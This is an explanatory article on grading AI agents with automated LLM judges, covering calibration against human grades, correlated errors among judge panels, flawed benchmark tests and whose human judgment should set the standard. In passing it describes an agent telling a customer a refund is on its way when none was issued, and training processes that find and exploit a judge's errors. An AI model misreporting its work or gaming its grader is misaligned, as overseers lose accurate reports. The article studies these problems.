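# Keeping a human standard in AI agent evaluation, and calibrating the automated judge

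## How AI agents are graded and where people come in

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a company database. Developers grade the work to learn how often the agents succeed. A short program can check the result of a simple task, but for other tasks a person has to read through what the agent did. Since 2023 developers have increasingly given that reading to another language model, called a judge. They use its verdicts to compare two versions of an agent, decide whether a new version is fit for release, and monitor agents that already deal with customers. In each case they rely on the judge to pass and fail roughly the same work that competent people would.

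### One refund, from request to record

An AI support agent at an online shop might hear from a customer who wants to return a water bottle and get back the $54.04 she paid for it. The agent has a written policy and tools for checking a customer's identity, looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation. The policy allows refunds of up to $100 if the agent has first checked the customer's identity and she has agreed to the details. In a good run, the agent checks her identity, finds the order, tells her how much she will get back and on which card, and waits for her to agree before issuing the refund.

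Researchers test agents in simulated shops much like this one. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, fifteen tools and a returns policy, and had a language model play the customer.

A transcript is the full record of one run, consisting of every message, every tool call with its result, and the final output. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may end a run by telling a customer "Your refund is on its way" when the shop's database contains no refund. A grader that reads only the messages cannot detect the error.

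### Programs, people and judges

A grader is anything that turns a run into a score. In *τ-bench*, the grader is a program that compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the sum 54.04. The program is fast, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, but preparing the tasks takes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues had to word each customer's instructions so that only one end state could be right, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to find the ambiguous ones.

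Such a program applies its author's idea of a right answer even to runs the author didn't anticipate, and it can pass bad work or fail good work. Yao and colleagues point out that it would pass an agent that issued the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, because the database looks the same either way. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents, and found that failing good work was the more common error. The rule-based checks that came with the benchmarks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts passed, though when the checks did pass a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, in part because a check that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". After researchers repaired the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive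 set-up, it scored 95%. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to the make-believe shop, notes that even after revision the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without one fixed answer.

A person can read the transcript, look in the database and notice something nobody had thought to check, but this takes time. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' work on 305 desktop-computer tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in all. Marking a refund conversation as simply pass or fail might take five minutes, but a shop with 10,000 such conversations a day would still need about a hundred full-time readers. Specialists also cost more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

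A judge is far cheaper. The best one Wang and colleagues tried graded the whole set for $249.60, or about 82 cents a run. It matched the human labels on whether the agent had completed each subgoal 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%). It did much worse on whether a subgoal was achievable at all in that environment, scoring 61.9 to the second person's 91.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

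Graders also differ in what evidence they can see. A program reads only the fields its author named, and an automated judge receives only what the developer gives it. A person can look further if the developer allows it. Lù and colleagues let their experts open the web environment when the screenshots left them unsure. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instead gave three annotators exactly what the judge received: its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a record of changes to the database. This restricted design measures whether the judge interprets the evidence as people do, but it cannot reveal that the evidence was too thin, which people with wider access might notice.

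Most developers mix the methods. In Anthropic's refund example, programs confirm that the agent called the identity check and that the refund went through and was no more than $100, while a judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. Anthropic's guide advises using programs where possible, judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the other two. In 2025, developers relied more heavily on people. When Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked builders of agents in real or pilot use how they graded them, 74% named human checking, 52% a judge and 42% rules, with several answers allowed. These percentages cover only 31 systems, but in separate interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review some of the agent's work.

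### How a judge reaches a verdict

The method began with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named it "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Nobody could write a program to check the answers, and human grading was "exceptionally slow and costly". They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick the better of two answers, and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. These results did much to make LLM judges acceptable, but they concern preferences between chatbot answers, whereas an agent's grader usually has to pass or fail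 a single run.

To grade the refund agent, a person first writes the rubric, a written list of criteria: did the agent check the customer's identity before moving any money, did it state the right amount, and did the customer agree? Software then assembles a prompt containing the judge's instructions, the task, the rubric and the transcript, or only the final output instead of the transcript in simpler set-ups. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, is fairly typical. It asks the model to be neutral, look for errors and inconsistencies, write out its analysis first and finish with TRUE or FALSE in a fixed format. Software extracts that last word, and the share of TRUEs across a thousand runs becomes the agent's pass rate.

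At each of these steps, the developer makes choices that can change the verdict. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of the rubric, and an explicit option to answer "Unknown", since a model without that option may make something up. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts every turn and tool call into the prompt, together with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The score is the share of questions the judge answers with yes, and a developer can give the riskier steps more weight. The only web page that Lù and colleagues show their judge is the last one, as a screenshot or as structured text. Giving the judge more material costs more and can exceed technical limits. Wang and colleagues sent the judge each run in full, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and only one family of models accepted requests of that size.

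Some newer judges are agents too. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that split an assessment into parts and use tools to gather evidence and verify claims. Such a judge could check the shop's database for the refund instead of relying on the agent's message about it.

### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

Agent runs are hard to judge partly because they are long. The runs that Wang and colleagues collected average 55 steps, and one research run described by Gritta and colleagues was more than 400,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text). The decisive error may be in a single step. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists some errors that judges make with agents in particular: they overlook a wrong value passed to a tool or a call to a tool that does not exist, or they prefer the longer of two runs whether or not the extra steps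 added anything. If the refund agent promises $54.04 in its message but enters $45.04 in the tool call, a judge that gives most weight to the courteous conversation will pass the run.

An agent can also reach the goal but do damage on the way, such as by cancelling a second order that the customer wanted to keep. Lù and colleagues therefore had their experts answer a separate question about side effects. The experts had flagged only about 7% of the runs that a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects. That model is small and now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current judges. But it suggests that a judge's accuracy on task success may be weak evidence of its accuracy on side effects.

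An agent can often reach a goal by several acceptable routes. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the test as written. The guide concludes that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Gritta and colleagues favor grading the path, at least in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where a correct answer reached by skipping required steps gives false confidence. In one of their tasks, a question about Formula 1 results, GPT-4.1 found the right answer but did the final sum without the code tool that the procedure required. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure more closely, scoring 97 out of 100 against GPT-4.1's 84, but got the answer wrong. One task proves little in general, but this one shows that the agent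 that follows the procedure more closely can still get the wrong answer.

Grading the refund agent requires some of both views. The agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order, but it must check the customer's identity before it pays the refund. Someone has to decide which steps are optional, because that can't be determined from the transcript.

Mistakes on these points do not simply average out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents that operate smartphones, warns that a judge wrong on 10 to 15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank. For example, suppose people would pass 74% of one agent's runs and 70% of another's. If the judge wrongly fails a tenth of the first agent's good runs, perhaps because that agent writes tersely, its score drops to about 67%, below the weaker agent's 70%.

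### Calibration

The usual remedy is calibration, which means comparing a judge's verdicts with human grades (people's verdicts on individual runs) and then adjusting the judge or correcting its scores. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 refund runs and the judge passes 80 of the same runs. The developer might read the runs where they disagree, find that in most of them the customer never agreed to the refund, and rewrite the rubric's line on customer agreement. Or the developer could leave the judge unchanged and correct its pass rate. Anthropic uses "calibrate" in this sense when it advises developers to calibrate judges closely with human experts.

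Forecasters and many machine-learning researchers use "calibration" differently, to mean a match between stated confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. A judge that outputs only pass or fail gives no confidence level, so it can't be tested this way, but a developer can still compare its verdicts with people's. If a judge does give confidence levels, somebody must decide which verdicts are right before anyone can check whether those given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

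When people use an automated judge to grade an agent, they also need to decide who checks the judge and against what standard. They use a judge because they cannot read every run, so they cannot check every verdict either. A second judge could check the first, but it would need checking too. Human grades are not perfectly steady, since people revise their criteria as they read more runs, and the judge's scoring may also shift when its maker updates the underlying model.

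## Deciding whether an evaluation needs a human standard

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts methods of verifying AI output by where their standard of correctness comes from, and puts the difficulty of checking one judge with another in a single line: "Every judge needs a judge." Philosophers call this a regress, a chain of justifications in which each link needs a further one. The argument that the chain must end with people runs like this:

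1. Anyone who reports a score claims that the work meets some standard.
2. A judge's score is evidence for that claim only if someone has checked the judge against the standard.
3. Checking the judge against another judge only moves the question to the other judge.
4. So the chain of checks must end in something that is not a judge.
5. Where the standard is what people need or will accept, only people can supply that end.

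Suppose an automated judge passes 800 of an agent's 1,000 refund runs, and the shop reports that the agent handled 80% of refunds properly. If a larger model agrees with 950 of the 1,000 verdicts, the shop has learned only that the two models usually judge transcripts the same way. Both may have counted a customer's "whatever" as agreement to the refund. Somebody has to compare the verdicts with what the shop means by "properly" to find such mistakes.

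A chain of judges must end in something outside itself, such as a database record or a program that runs. Human judgment is needed only when no such check is available. Most of the practical disagreement is about how often that is the case.

Measurement science has long used chains of this kind. The international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *metrological traceability* as the property of a result that can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same definition. For example, a factory checks a kitchen scale against its weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and so on up to a national standard. A judge's chain is shorter, running from the judge to a sample of human grades, and from those to the people whose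 judgment the score stands for. Uncertainty builds up there too. If a judge matches the graders' pass-or-fail verdicts on 90% of runs, and the graders apply the intended standard correctly on 90%, the judge could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of runs, depending on how many of its disagreements fall on the graders' mistakes.

The comparison fails at the end of the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram since 2019, and that value is the same in every laboratory. No constant defines a clear explanation of a refund. A judge's chain ends with people, who differ from one another and change their minds, and another shop may reasonably choose different people.

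### Whether every judge needs a check

A developer can use a score as an alarm without knowing whether it measures the quality of the agent's work. If the pass rate drops from 80% to 60% overnight, something has probably broken. But once she uses the score to choose which version of the agent to release, she is claiming that the version with the higher score does better work. If the judge happens to give longer emails higher scores, she may release the wordier agent.

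The objection that researchers have already checked the judges is harder to answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people annotated each of 1,994 items, and their average agreement with one another was a kappa of 0.801. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Twenty-three models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, and four others were even more consistent. A developer could pick one of these models and skip the human grades.

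But that result required nearly 6,000 human annotations, so the study followed the rule that its result seems to make unnecessary. The result also holds only for the kind of item those people annotated. Wang and colleagues' best judge came close to human agreement on one question about desktop-computer runs but fell far short on another. Since a judge's performance can differ this much between two questions about the same run, a developer has little reason to expect a judge that did well on someone else's data to do well on her own.

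How much checking a judge needs depends on what its verdicts are used for. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge's position in a system matters more than its accuracy. A judge that is occasionally wrong can still give useful advice. But if it has final authority over a process that improves an agent through thousands of rounds, the process will find and exploit the judge's errors. The paper extends this caution to every model added to correct the judge. A team that uses its judge only to decide which conversations staff should read first can therefore use a lighter check. It still needs some check, because staff who read only the flagged conversations will notice false alarms but never see the bad runs that the judge missed.

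### Adding more judges

A second judge that can use tools, like the judges in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, may overturn a verdict that rested on the agent's polite message. This is an improvement over repeating the first judge's work, but the shop's database record settles the matter. Under Yin's rule, an outside source can anchor a verdict only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test. The result of running a program qualifies, but another language model's opinion does not, because it comes from the same kind of process and tends to make the same mistakes.

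The more popular proposal is to let many judges vote. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgments more closely than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. The idea goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added and approaches certainty.

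Language models may not err independently, however. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning of this in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, which considers using models to decide which documents answer a search query. They noted that many models learn from very similar collections of web text, so their judgments may be highly correlated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this goes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered short questions about pairs of sentences, such as whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each question came from a collection in which 100 people had answered it, and Kohli took the people's majority answer as correct. For every pair of models he then calculated how strongly their errors went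 together, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that correlation a panel of any size gives at most about 2.6 votes.

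On the first of three sets of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of nine independent voters with these models' individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Verga and colleagues' result can still hold because, as Kohli points out, they compared their panel with the average single judge. A developer who wants to use the best judge instead needs human grades to identify it.

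When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Choosing models from different companies did not solve this problem, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

These were short classification questions, very different from 55-step agent runs, and newer models may differ more from one another. People share errors too. Kohli estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the models' figure. But he drew ten labels at random for each question, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same errors, so the comparison probably makes people look somewhat more independent than they are. Even so, the model panel's answers did not reveal its shared errors, and Kohli could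 detect them only because 100 people had answered every question.

A smaller example comes from Yin's test of his own classification scheme. Several copies of a language model independently sorted some 50 verification methods into his levels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 to 0.84 among the copies but 0.43 to 0.55 between the copies and Yin. Yin concludes that agreement among models shows that others can repeat the procedure, but leaves open whether its answers are right.

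A panel of judges may even increase the need for human grades. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, point out that a developer needs human grades to choose the judges, to fit the rule that combines their votes, and to confirm that the combination works. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns of votes, and a rule that treats each pattern separately needs enough human grades to cover them. In 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, simpler rules that need fewer grades had lower error, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

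Some philosophers of measurement would question whether the chain needs an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hasok Chang's history of temperature, in which people without a trustworthy thermometer first ordered things from hot to cold by crude methods. They then built instruments that roughly matched that order and used the instruments to correct it. They kept most of the existing standard each time they revised it. Developers do something similar when a disagreement with the judge leads them to rewrite the rubric.

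Chang's account is a good reason not to demand a perfect or permanent end to the chain. But the rounds he describes made progress because they brought in independent evidence. For example, scientists could check a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which can be used without assuming the law of thermal expansion. Judges that have learned from much the same text provide far less independent evidence about one another, but human grades can supply it even if they are sometimes wrong.

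### Tests, proofs and outcomes

Many evaluations don't need human grades as their final standard. A program can check whether $54.04 left the shop's account, and a panel of customers would add nothing. The objection to a human standard is that developers could check most agent work this way if they wrote enough tests.

Software is the best place to examine that claim, because programmers have relied on tests for decades. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch, a change to the code. It passes if the project's tests then succeed. Each project also has maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, published a study of whether maintainers would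 accept the patches that pass.

The researchers recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Together they covered 95 of the 500 problems and reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (patches submitted for review) from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI wrote each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They could not run the usual automated checks because the patches applied to old versions of the code, so the researchers told them the patches had passed tests.

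METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On that scale, the automated scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

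The 68% comes from few patches, so chance alone could place the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, which by a rough calculation would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and METR cautions that newer models might do better. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often maintainers would reject an agent's code today, but it is much better evidence that passing the tests did not guarantee satisfying the maintainers.

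The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help explain the gap. Some patches did not fix the fault or broke other parts of the program, and more thorough tests might have caught those. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A developer can turn some conventions into automatic rules, but only after learning them from the maintainers, and each maintainer decides how much untidiness to accept.

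Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that 5 to 10% of the resulting set was flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a further review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

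In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. One problem was based on a human patch that fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the agent's description mentioned only one. OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower than the audit's 59.4%. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

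OpenAI's audit also weakens METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found one problem where valid work had failed the tests. If such errors are as common as the audit suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as failures, and the true gap is somewhat narrower.

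OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original human fixes exactly, and models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its second audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. This time, AI agents did much of the searching. Their review, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. Engineers reviewed the same suspect tasks, five to a task, and identified 249. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

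A proof checker gives a more certain result than a test. Lean is a language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement together with its proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true, and a human grade would add nothing. But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what somebody meant to prove. Yin makes this point about Safe, a system in which a language model turns steps of reasoning into formal statements and Lean checks their proofs, but nobody checks that the statements match the reasoning.

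The shop could have the same problem. Suppose the owner wants a proof that the agent never refunds more than $100 on an order without approval. An engineer writes the formal statement as "no single refund exceeds $100", and Lean accepts the proof. The agent could still issue two unapproved $60 refunds on one order, which would violate the policy but not the theorem. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to read the formal statement, but only once, even if it covers thousands of runs.

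Real outcomes are the remaining candidate. Yin distinguishes evidence that someone authorized an action, evidence that the action took place, and evidence that an answer is true, which are easy to confuse. In the refund example, a recorded "yes" shows that the customer authorized the refund, and the database shows that the money moved, but neither shows that the policy allowed the refund. Later outcomes, such as complaints or merged code that a project later removes, can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But they arrive after release, and a complaint is itself a customer's judgment.

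### When people are wrong

The maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. This makes a human standard harder to defend, because a developer may wonder why the maintainers' verdicts should count for more than an automated judge's.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for this doubt, using two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher set out to measure. Early studies mostly tried to show that automated judges were valid by correlating their scores with human scores. That works only if the human scores are valid, and researchers have often collected them with undefined criteria and vague instructions.

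Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later researchers tested automated judges against these ratings, but one team asked the judge to score each summary alone from 1 to 3, with its own definition of fluency, and another used a scale of 1 to 100. The judges and the human raters were therefore answering different questions, which makes the correlations between their scores hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when the people were unsure.

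How damaging this is depends on what the human verdicts are for. Sometimes a person is only checking a fact. Whether the refund reached the customer's card does not depend on anyone's opinion, so there is no reason to prefer a verdict just because a human gave it, and the shop should use a more accurate method if one exists. Yin gives an example from a set of fictional medical cases, in which a language model sometimes gave a confident diagnosis without enough evidence. A simple rule that looked for missing information in the case record flagged three such diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin alone decided that the reviewer was wrong, so the example illustrates the point but does not measure how often rules beat people.

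In other cases, people's judgment determines whether the work is good. An explanation is clear to customers if they can follow it, and there is nothing more to its clarity that a better instrument could measure. A patch is fit to merge if the project's maintainers would accept it after reviewing it properly. If two maintainers disagree about style, they may hold different standards without either being wrong, and the developer then has to decide whose judgment the score should represent.

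People can still make mistakes in these cases. A maintainer who overlooks a line of code has failed by her own standard, and would agree if someone pointed it out. The human standard is therefore the judgment the chosen people would stand by after examining the evidence properly, and a single quick verdict is only a sample of it. The 68% probably reflects a mix of mistakes, differences in taste, changes in the projects' standards since the original merge, and the effect of working without the usual tools. METR's data cannot separate these. For the same reason, Kohli warns that the majority answer of his 100 people may only be the most common preference where opinion was divided.

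So the criticisms by Chehbouni and colleagues are a reason to collect human grades more carefully, with clear criteria and more than one grader. They do not identify another source for such a standard. An automated judge may well be more consistent than people are, but it can still consistently pass an explanation that confuses the customer.

Many lines in a rubric combine a fact with a judgment. What a customer wrote before a refund is a fact, but the shop has to decide whether "ok, I guess" counts as agreement. If nobody decides, the automated judge's verdict settles it by default. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model has to adopt one reading of a criterion when it must give a verdict on a borderline case. The model then makes the value judgment instead of people, but its output looks as if it followed directly from the rubric. More detailed rubrics reduce the problem,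 but some borderline cases remain.

### Which evaluations need human grades

To decide whether an evaluation needs a human standard, a developer can imagine that the people the work is for have carefully considered all the evidence and still disagree with the automated check. If those people would be wrong, the score measures a fact, and people are needed only to choose the check and make sure it fits the task. If the check would be wrong, the score stands for human judgment, and the developer needs human grades.

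| What the score is meant to show | Who is in error if they disagree | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund reached the customer's card | The people | Choose the database check |
| The agent checked the customer's identity before paying | The people | Write the rule about the order of steps |
| A formal proof is valid | The people | Confirm that the statement means what they intended |
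| A patch passes the project's tests | The people | Choose the tests |
| Maintainers would merge the patch | The check | Grade a sample of patches |
| Customers can follow the agent's explanation | The check | Grade a sample of runs |

The table lists one patch twice because whether an evaluation needs a human standard depends on the claim being made. A developer who reports only that an agent passes 60% of the tests doesn't need a maintainer's judgment. If she also says that the agent can resolve 60% of a project's faults, that is a claim about what maintainers will accept, and the tests alone don't support it.

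A developer who uses a program to grade runs should have people read some of the runs it fails and some it passes before trusting the rest of its grades. Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but others found faults when they examined the problems that a strong model kept failing.

People and programs can also share the work of judging. For one standard collection of search results, people spent more than 700 hours judging over 86,000 documents. Faggioli and colleagues describe an alternative in which people write questions that a relevant document should answer, and a program counts how many each document answers. People no longer judge each document, but they still decide what counts as relevant.

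How much human grading is worthwhile depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Yin thinks it may be acceptable for a model to check its own work on a low-stakes summary. When errors would be serious and nobody can state the requirement formally, he recommends using the best available check plus human review.

Human grades are a check on the judge only if people give them independently. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against the common set-up in which a person sees the judge's score and corrects it if necessary, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before they read the automated analysis. The shop could check the $54.04 against the database and have its staff grade a sample of transcripts, with the judge's verdicts removed, for clarity and for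 whether the customer agreed.

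## Choosing whose judgment counts

Human grades for the refund agent could come from the shop's staff, its customers, hired raters, or the company that built the agent. These people would often disagree about the same transcript, and with good reason. A customer may be delighted that the agent refunded a bottle she had used for a year, while the shop's returns specialist fails the run because the policy excludes used goods. Human grades therefore mean little until the shop has decided who should give them.

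### What each grader knows and wants

Five kinds of people could grade the refund agent. The last column of the table lists the incentives each has because of their pay or position. These incentives can affect even an honest grader's verdict.

| Grader | Knows | May overlook | Has reason to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns specialist (domain expert) | The policy, its exceptions and the usual frauds | What confuses someone who has never read the policy | Work done the way the profession does it |
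| Customer (end user) | Whether the explanation made sense to her | The policy, and what the refund costs the shop | A quick refund |
| Complaints clerk (lives with the result) | Which mistakes come back weeks later | The many runs that nobody complains about | Fewer disputes, even if the agent refuses too much |
| Paid rater | The rubric, and patterns across hundreds of runs | Whatever the rubric leaves out | To finish quickly and match the other raters |
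| Developer | Which tools and records the agent had, and why it failed | How the work looks to someone outside the company | A higher score |

None of these people is the best grader for the whole rubric. Customers have the final word on whether they can follow an explanation. They can't tell whether the agent applied an exception correctly, but the specialist can. The clerk would make a poor sole grader because she sees a skewed sample of runs, but she can tell the others which mistakes to look for. The developer is often the easiest person to ask and is well placed to work out why a run failed, but has the most to gain from a lenient verdict.

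Paid raters also differ in background. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that anyone using an automated judge should answer in writing, including who the evaluation is for, who is funding the judge's use, and whose values the criteria reflect. It cites a study of data from marginalized communities, in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who were not. A rater without that background can follow the rubric carefully and still misread the text.

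### One expert or a panel

The simplest arrangement is to name one expert and treat her verdict as final. If the returns specialist decides that "ok, I guess" counts as agreement to a refund, the developer has an answer the same day and can apply it to every later run. One person is also likely to be more consistent than five people with different habits, and everyone knows whom to ask about a borderline case. This is a reasonable choice for a small company with one person who clearly understands the work.

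When only one person grades, there is no way to tell which judgments are peculiar to that person. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators score 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, at roughly half an hour per conversation. One criterion was whether the agent still achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In one set of retail conversations, the three annotators' average scores on this criterion were 0.197, 0.258 and 0.652, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published ratios imply that GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, averaged about 0.44, more than twice the strictest annotator's average and about a third below the most lenient one's.

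Singh and colleagues compared the judge only with the annotator whose average was 0.197, and concluded that it was too generous. If they had used the most lenient annotator as the standard, they would have concluded that it was too strict. The score of 0.258 deserves less weight than the other two, because the annotator who gave it has identical retail averages in all three set-ups tested.

On other criteria, the choice of annotator hardly mattered. For safety around irreversible actions in one set of telecom conversations, the three annotators' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.17, so any of the three would have exposed the gap. A developer can't know in advance which criteria depend on the choice of annotator, so it makes sense to have several people grade the same small set of runs before giving one of them the final say.

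A panel is also less vulnerable to one grader's bad day, but its members will disagree. The usual solution is a majority vote, which works well when the disagreements come from mistakes. If four graders notice that the agent quoted the wrong amount and a fifth misses it, the vote corrects the fifth. But a vote also overrules graders in the minority who were applying a different standard, as if they had made a mistake.

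Suppose five people grade 100 refund runs, and one of them is blind and uses a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. All five fail the same 10 runs because the agent gave a wrong amount. In another 20 runs, the agent sends the return label as a picture with no accompanying text. The four sighted graders pass these runs, and the blind grader fails them because she couldn't have returned anything. The results depend on how the shop combines the verdicts:

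- The majority vote passes 90% of the runs.
- The average of all the individual verdicts is 86%.
- The blind grader passes 70%.

A judge that passes all 20 picture-only runs would agree with the majority every time, and the developer would call it perfectly calibrated. Recruiting a larger panel in the same proportions would not change the result, and choosing graders at random would not help much. If one customer in 50 is blind, about nine in ten random panels of five would have no blind member.

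Condorcet's argument for majority voting assumes there is one right answer and every voter is trying to find it. Here the graders have different needs, and all five verdicts are correct for the person who gave them. The shop can keep the blind grader's standard by making "a customer using a screen reader can use the label" a separate criterion, and giving people who use screen readers the final word on it. But not every dissenter should get a veto. If one grader fails every message containing an exclamation mark, the shop may reasonably ignore that standard. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to ask dissenters for their reasons and decide which to accept.

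Singh and colleagues had a fourth, senior annotator decide when the others disagreed strongly about a conversation, instead of taking a simple majority vote. This combines the two arrangements well, since the panel finds the contested runs and one person with authority decides them. But the senior annotator can erase a minority's standard as easily as a vote can, so the individual grades are worth keeping alongside the final one.

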